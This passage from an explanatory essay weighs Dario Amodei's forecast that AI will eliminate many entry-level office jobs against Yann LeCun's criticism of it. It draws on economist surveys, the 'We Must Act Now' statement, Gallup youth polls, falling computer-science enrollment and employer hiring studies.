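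McAfee's view is less clear, because no recent comment by him on Amodei's forecast has turned up. *The Second Machine Age*, which he wrote with Brynjolfsson, prominently compares computers to the steam engine. But the book came out in 2014, nearly nine years before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what either author now thinks about junior office jobs, and McAfee may not share Brynjolfsson's recent views.

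### The Wall Street Journal survey

Acemoglu and Autor were among the 16 economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s June 2026 survey, according to MIT Stone Center's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026). So was Bharat Chandar, Brynjolfsson's co-author on the payroll study. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar confirms that eight panelists expected no net change in jobs and five expected a net loss, but he counts two who expected a net gain, not three.

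The figure of three comes from the newsletter Platformer, and beSpacific repeated it. Chandar's count is probably more accurate, since he took part and names all five who predicted losses. He also refers to 15 respondents, so one panelist may have skipped the question.

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, his co-author on the task model, were among the five, but Autor was not. The five thought AI was more likely to replace workers than to complement them, and expected it to reduce demand for white-collar work. So at least one economist LeCun recommended agrees with Amodei about the direction of change in office jobs.

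The survey doesn't test Amodei's dates, because its question set no time limit. Chandar had about 50 years in mind. The question also left "net job loss" undefined, and he took it to mean a fall in the share of people of prime working age who are in the labor force. He expects such a fall mainly because he thinks AI will make people rich enough to stop working, rather than because they can't find jobs. They would not count as unemployed, so his prediction could come true with unemployment at 4%.

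Other panelists may have read the question differently. Chandar thinks those who answered "no change" probably meant either a very small change or a very uncertain one, since an effect of exactly zero is almost impossible.

### "We Must Act Now"

Brynjolfsson and three other economists, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, organized the "We Must Act Now" statement and released it on 13 July. Most counts put the number of Nobel laureates among the first signers at 16, though Reuters counted 15 in *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026). Axios reported that the total number of signers grew from just over 200 to nearly 2,000 within days.

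The text is four sentences long. Besides the comparison with the Industrial Revolution and the warning about displacement, the signers write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could bring big gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to steer it so that it complements people.

At least three of the five economists LeCun named backed the statement. Brynjolfsson was an organizer, and Acemoglu said he was "so happy" to join. Autor is a co-director of the MIT Stone Center, which reports that its co-directors signed. Reuters, The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* and The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy* don't mention Aghion or McAfee among the signers. But these outlets name only a small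 fraction of the signers, so either man may have signed.

ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that Bengio had signed the same warning as Acemoglu. Three months earlier, in April, LeCun had told people to listen to Acemoglu about jobs and not to Bengio.

The signers from AI companies included OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Korinek had joined Anthropic's economic research team in March. LeCun's complaint about vested interests applies to these signers, but not to Acemoglu, who also signed and who accuses the same companies of having too much power.

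The statement is much weaker than Amodei's forecast. It gives no percentage of jobs or unemployment rate, and it doesn't mention entry-level or office work. Its only time frame is the ten years to July 2036 in which AI may become more powerful. That period ends six years after Amodei's deadline, and it applies to the technology, not to its effect on jobs.

The statement is also a chain of possibilities. AI *may* become radically more powerful, which *could* transform the economy, which *could* displace people on a large scale. Somebody who gave each step a 50% chance, assuming the previous one happened, would put the chance of large-scale displacement at one in eight and could still honestly sign. The signatures show that many economists take the risk seriously, but not how likely they think it is.

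The signers could also be right about displacement and LeCun right to doubt lasting mass unemployment, if displaced workers soon found other jobs.

Comments from economists LeCun named suggest a change of mood. Brynjolfsson told the *New York Times* that there had been "a notable change in the profession", The Next Web reported. Acemoglu told the same newspaper that if AI did to white-collar work what robots did to factories, only faster, it "would be really disruptive, really costly for people's livelihoods". He still doubted that AI would move as fast as its promoters claim.

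### The critics

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought the signers were asking policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". According to Axios, he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and he said the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. On this view, the potential gains from AI are so large that clumsy rules could do more harm than they were meant to prevent.

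Acemoglu had answered a similar point in the *New York Times* discussion a month earlier, when Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the Industrial Revolution had no committee of stakeholders. Acemoglu agreed, and said that the early results included children working to death in coal mines and lower wages for many workers. He is right about the mines, but Britain eventually dealt with child labor by restricting it, not by controlling how engineers designed engines. His example is therefore a better argument for protecting workers from a technology than for choosing its direction, which is what Acemoglu wants.

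His case for steering rests on where investment is going. After the statement came out, he wrote on X that the industry's focus on AGI was "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". As an example of the alternative, he had said in June that the right AI tool could make a novice electrician ten times as productive, but that most investment was going elsewhere. Cochrane could fairly ask why officials would be better than investors at spotting such tools.

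Other critics wanted more action. Jason Cherubini, a finance executive at a media company, said in *A Call For AI Clarity, From Leading Thinkers And Doers* (McKendrick, 2026) that the statement "lacks teeth" because it doesn't ask companies to do anything specific. The Next Web similarly complained that the text names no bills or institutions. The lack of specifics weakens Cochrane's objection a little, since it is hard to show that a policy would do damage when nobody has proposed one.

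Some of the signers do have concrete proposals. In his latest book, Acemoglu calls for a stronger safety net, limits on the dominance of large technology companies and a reassessment of how capital gains and wages are taxed. But executives from Google and OpenAI might not have signed a statement that included limits on their own companies.

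## Whether the forecast itself does harm

In April 2026, LeCun called Amodei's warning "destructive" and "dangerous". In July he signed "We Must Act Now", so he presumably thinks that some public warnings about AI and jobs do good. The two positions are compatible if the harm comes from something in Amodei's warning that the July statement lacks, such as its numbers and short deadline.

Such a forecast might frighten young people, put students off useful subjects, lead employers to end junior hiring too soon, or push governments into bad policy. Establishing each of these harms would require different evidence.

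### LeCun's explanation

About two weeks after the April posts, LeCun told Axios that "a small proportion of high school students are actually kind of depressed". He said they had read that AI would take jobs and even cause human extinction, and they took it seriously. He gave no figure or source. Even 1% of American high school students would be roughly 170,000 people.

His explanation only partly concerns Amodei's jobs forecast. Axios applied LeCun's phrase "extremely destructive" to fears of extinction, while Angelo applied it to all the warnings together. Extinction is far more frightening than a long search for a first job, and if a teenager has read both predictions, it is hard to say how much of their distress comes from the jobs forecast.

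LeCun also said students should still go to college because AI will increase demand for educated people who think critically. He advised them to study subjects "with a long shelf life", such as physics or electrical engineering. The advice is sensible, but his reason for attending college is a prediction about the labor market, and a student who borrows money for a degree because of it will still owe the money if he is wrong.

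### Distress among the young

The figure the press cites most often comes from Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of Americans aged 14 to 29. In it, 31% said AI makes them angry, up from 22% a year earlier. Anxiety was more common but had not risen. Angelo mistakenly gave both percentages as the share who were "anxious or angry" about AI.

| "Artificial intelligence makes me…" | 2025 | 2026 |
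|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 22% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% |
| Anxious | About the same as in 2026 | 42% |

The correction slightly weakens the case against Amodei. A warning about jobs should mainly make people anxious, but anxiety held steady over a year in which he repeated the forecast several times. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Gallup interviewed 1,572 people between 24 February and 4 March 2026, so their answers also predate the clip's return in April.

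Gallup asked respondents how AI makes them feel, not what they had read about jobs, and they had other reasons to dislike it. Eight in ten thought AI tools were likely to make learning harder. But worry about work did increase. Among those with jobs, 48% said the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh its benefits, up from 37%. Of the people who never use AI, 59% felt angry about it, compared with 18% of those who use it every day, perhaps because familiarity is reassuring or because angry people avoid it.

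Young people were worrying about AI and jobs well before May 2025. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that half of 326 Harvard students were concerned about their job prospects. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports average career stress of 4.54 out of 7, but it surveyed only 28 students, 12 of whom chose 4. In August 2026, Gallup's *Walton Family Foundation Gen Z Research* described young Americans as generally optimistic about the future but less confident that they were prepared for it.

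None of this shows that job forecasts make teenagers depressed. Angelo, whose article is sympathetic to LeCun, says no research is available on how such warnings affect high school students. LeCun may have met some of these students or heard about them from their parents, but he is assuming that the forecasts made them depressed.

### Students leaving computer science

In fall 2026, enrollment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programs, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6%. Palmer and Knott (2026) point out in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* that these early figures come from about 46% of institutions. They may change in January.

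The Clearinghouse counts students but doesn't ask why they chose their subjects. Matthew Holsapple, its senior director of research, said of the possible effects of new student loan limits and other policies, "All we can see is that those enrollments are changing."

The fall in computing enrollment probably has several overlapping causes. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that enrollment fell as job postings for software developers dropped, and a student who has never heard of Amodei can still notice that older friends aren't getting hired. Fewer international students were also arriving, which Holsapple cited alongside AI as a reason for an earlier fall in computing enrollment, according to the broadcaster KQED. The drop in international students probably matters most in graduate programs. The fall is probably also a correction after a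 boom. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes how colleges expanded while the subject was surging in popularity.

The timing weakens the case for blaming Amodei's forecast for the decline in computing enrollment. The National Student Clearinghouse reported that enrollment was already falling in fall 2025, by 14% in graduate programs. Amodei had made his forecast only that May, when many of that fall's students must already have applied.

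A poll of college students in October 2025 provides better evidence that beliefs about the future matter. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 42% of bachelor's degree students and 56% of associate degree students said AI had made them think at least a fair amount about changing their major. Of all the students polled, 16% said they had already changed because of AI's possible impact on jobs, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026). Among technology students, 70% had considered changing, but so had 54% of humanities students, so some of the switching may have been into technical subjects. The poll links the changes to students' expectations of AI, but not to any forecast.

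The effect on a student of leaving computer science depends on what they study instead and on who is right about jobs. Enrollment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2% in fall 2026, and engineering had grown in the spring. A student who switches from computer science to electrical engineering counts toward the 12.4% decline but is also following LeCun's advice. Other students are combining AI with another subject. The number of new computer science majors at Northwestern University has begun to shrink, but the department teaches so many students from other majors that its chair wants to hire three more professors.

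There is little evidence so far for LeCun's bigger fear, that students will skip college altogether. Enrollment of 18-year-olds fell by 0.7%, but that could be because there were fewer 18-year-olds.

### Employers who cut too early

Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, surveyed executives and concluded that companies were cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon be able to do. In a survey by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, cited by Tom's Hardware, 53% of chief executives said it was too early to judge the return on AI, up from 41% a year earlier. One researcher, writing in Fortune (2026) about an analysis of millions of employee reviews, argues that layoffs made in the name of AI turn workers against the technology and so cancel the expected productivity gains.

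For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed German managers at 1,435 firms in mid-2026. Of these managers, 31.3% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, 5.5% expected it to increase hiring, and 63% expected no effect. The share expecting a reduction was higher, at 41.9%, among managers whose revenue was falling and expected to keep falling. Their firms may be looking harder for savings, or AI may be a convenient explanation for cuts they would make anyway.

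These managers probably didn't get their expectations from Amodei. About two-thirds of them used AI at least several times a week, so they could judge it for themselves. They also seemed to consider the type of work involved. Rost and Stephany randomly assigned managers to answer questions about either standardized tasks or tasks that need judgment. Those asked about judgment tasks were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by about half a point on a five-point scale.

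The closest thing to a test of LeCun's worry is an experiment in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025). Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar asked 1,736 German tax firms how much of the work in four tax occupations machines could already do, then showed a random three-quarters of the firms some official estimates. The official estimate for tax clerks was 100%, and nearly every firm had guessed lower. Firms that saw the estimates for all four occupations raised their own estimate for clerks by about 13 percentage points.

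After one group of employers learned that their junior staff's work was highly automatable, they did not change their plans for hiring or dismissals, and a check of actual job advertisements found no change either. Instead, they planned more training and expected new tasks, such as checking compliance and working with AI.

The result may not carry over to large American companies. The typical firm surveyed had nine employees, and qualified tax clerks were scarce in Germany. Brüll and colleagues also gave firms one set of figures about current technology, which is much milder than a year of headlines about a bloodbath. They finished the survey in April 2025, before most firms had tried AI agents.

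### Bad policy

There is even less evidence that the forecast has led governments to adopt harmful policies, and LeCun has not spelled out such a charge about jobs. The closest research is on public opinion. Brüll and colleagues cite an experiment by Golin and Rauh in which information about automation increased people's support for redistribution but did little to make them want to retrain. If that holds for AI, warnings may influence people's votes more than their willingness to retrain, and whether that is harmful depends partly on one's politics.

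A government could overreact, for instance by taxing useful software because of predicted job losses that never come. Anthropic's framework reduces this risk by tying its costlier proposals to the unemployment rate.

### Amodei's duty to warn

Amodei had answered much of this criticism in May 2025, eleven months before LeCun made it. He told Axios that AI companies have "a duty and an obligation" to speak honestly about what lies ahead. He said skeptics who think he is exaggerating should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" He considered workers "already a little bit better off" if someone managed to warn them. He compared AI to a train that nobody can stop but that people can steer by ten degrees if they begin early.

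Honesty is a strong argument against anyone who wants Amodei to keep quiet. If he believes that half of junior office jobs may disappear, hiding that while selling the product would be worse than saying it. But honesty doesn't settle how he should say it. He could be just as honest by giving a probability and saying which jobs he means, which would also tell a worried student much more. LeCun has the same duty to be honest, and if he thinks the forecast is false, he is right to say so in public.

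The argument that the forecast helps people prepare depends on whether they can do anything useful with the warning. Governments can use it to start work on better statistics and wage insurance, which take years to set up. An 18-year-old will find it harder to use. Axios' list of remedies includes telling people that some jobs are so vulnerable that it is "worth reflecting on your career path now", but someone who has just dropped accounting for law because of AI may have gained nothing.

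### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about jobs can affect the outcome, because people react to it. The forecast is *self-fulfilling* if their reaction helps bring about what it predicts, and *self-defeating* if their reaction helps prevent it.

The Axios article that carried Amodei's warning also described the beginnings of a self-fulfilling forecast. Executives were discussing whether to hold back job listings until they knew if AI could do the work, and Axios itself required managers to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before it approved the post. If a law firm cancels an intake of ten trainees because its partners expect software to do the trainees' work within two years, those jobs are lost even if the software falls short. The practice was under way before Amodei went public, so his forecast can't have started it, but forecasts like his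 could spread it.

Amodei's forecast could partly defeat itself if it leads students to leave computer science. Suppose 1,000 people a year train for 1,000 junior programming jobs, and AI reduces the jobs to 800. Without any warning, 200 graduates would be unemployed. If the forecast had led 120 of them to switch to nursing and they had found work there, only 80 would be unemployed. Amodei could then be right about the job losses but wrong about the unemployment rate, partly because people believed him. But four-year students who started in fall 2026 will mostly graduate in spring 2030, just as his five-year forecast period ends, so their choices will have little effect on the result.

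This will make the forecast hard to judge in 2030. LeCun's supporters can blame frightened or credulous employers if junior jobs have halved, and Amodei's supporters can credit the warning if they haven't. Both explanations can be partly checked. Employers who cut too soon should run into trouble and start hiring again, so a loss that persists for years probably has a cause other than hype. Anyone who says the warning prevented the losses should be able to name what people did because of it, such as passing a law or starting a large retraining program, since if people did nothing and the jobs survived, the forecast was wrong.

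### False alarms and missed warnings

Even a forecast that is probably wrong can be worth making if the losses would be bad enough and a warning would reduce them. To use invented numbers, suppose a false alarm does 10 units of harm through needless worry, bad career choices and unnecessary cuts to junior posts, while a warning prevents 90 units of harm if the losses do come.

| Chance that the losses come | Expected harm from a false alarm if Amodei warns | Expected harm he fails to prevent if he stays silent |
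|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 8 | 18 |
| 50% | 5 | 45 |

With these numbers, warning is the better choice whenever the chance of the losses is above 10%. LeCun and Amodei could agree about the harms and still disagree about whether to warn, because LeCun thinks the losses are very unlikely. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave about a 5% chance of unemployment reaching 10% by 2030, though the survey didn't ask them about junior office jobs.

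The result depends at least as much on whether anyone acts on the warning. If people and governments mostly ignore it, so that it prevents 9 units of harm instead of 90, the chance of losses would have to exceed about 53% to justify the warning. Amodei's case for speaking out therefore depends on how well others prepare, which he doesn't control.

Amodei has some control over how much harm a false alarm does. If a more careful warning did 2 units of needless harm instead of 10 and was just as useful, it would be worth giving as long as the forecast had more than about a 2% chance of being right. He has never given a probability for the loss of half of entry-level jobs, and much of the coverage dropped the hedges he did include. LeCun's complaint is probably fairest as a criticism of how Amodei gave the warning, and Amodei could answer that without taking back the forecast.
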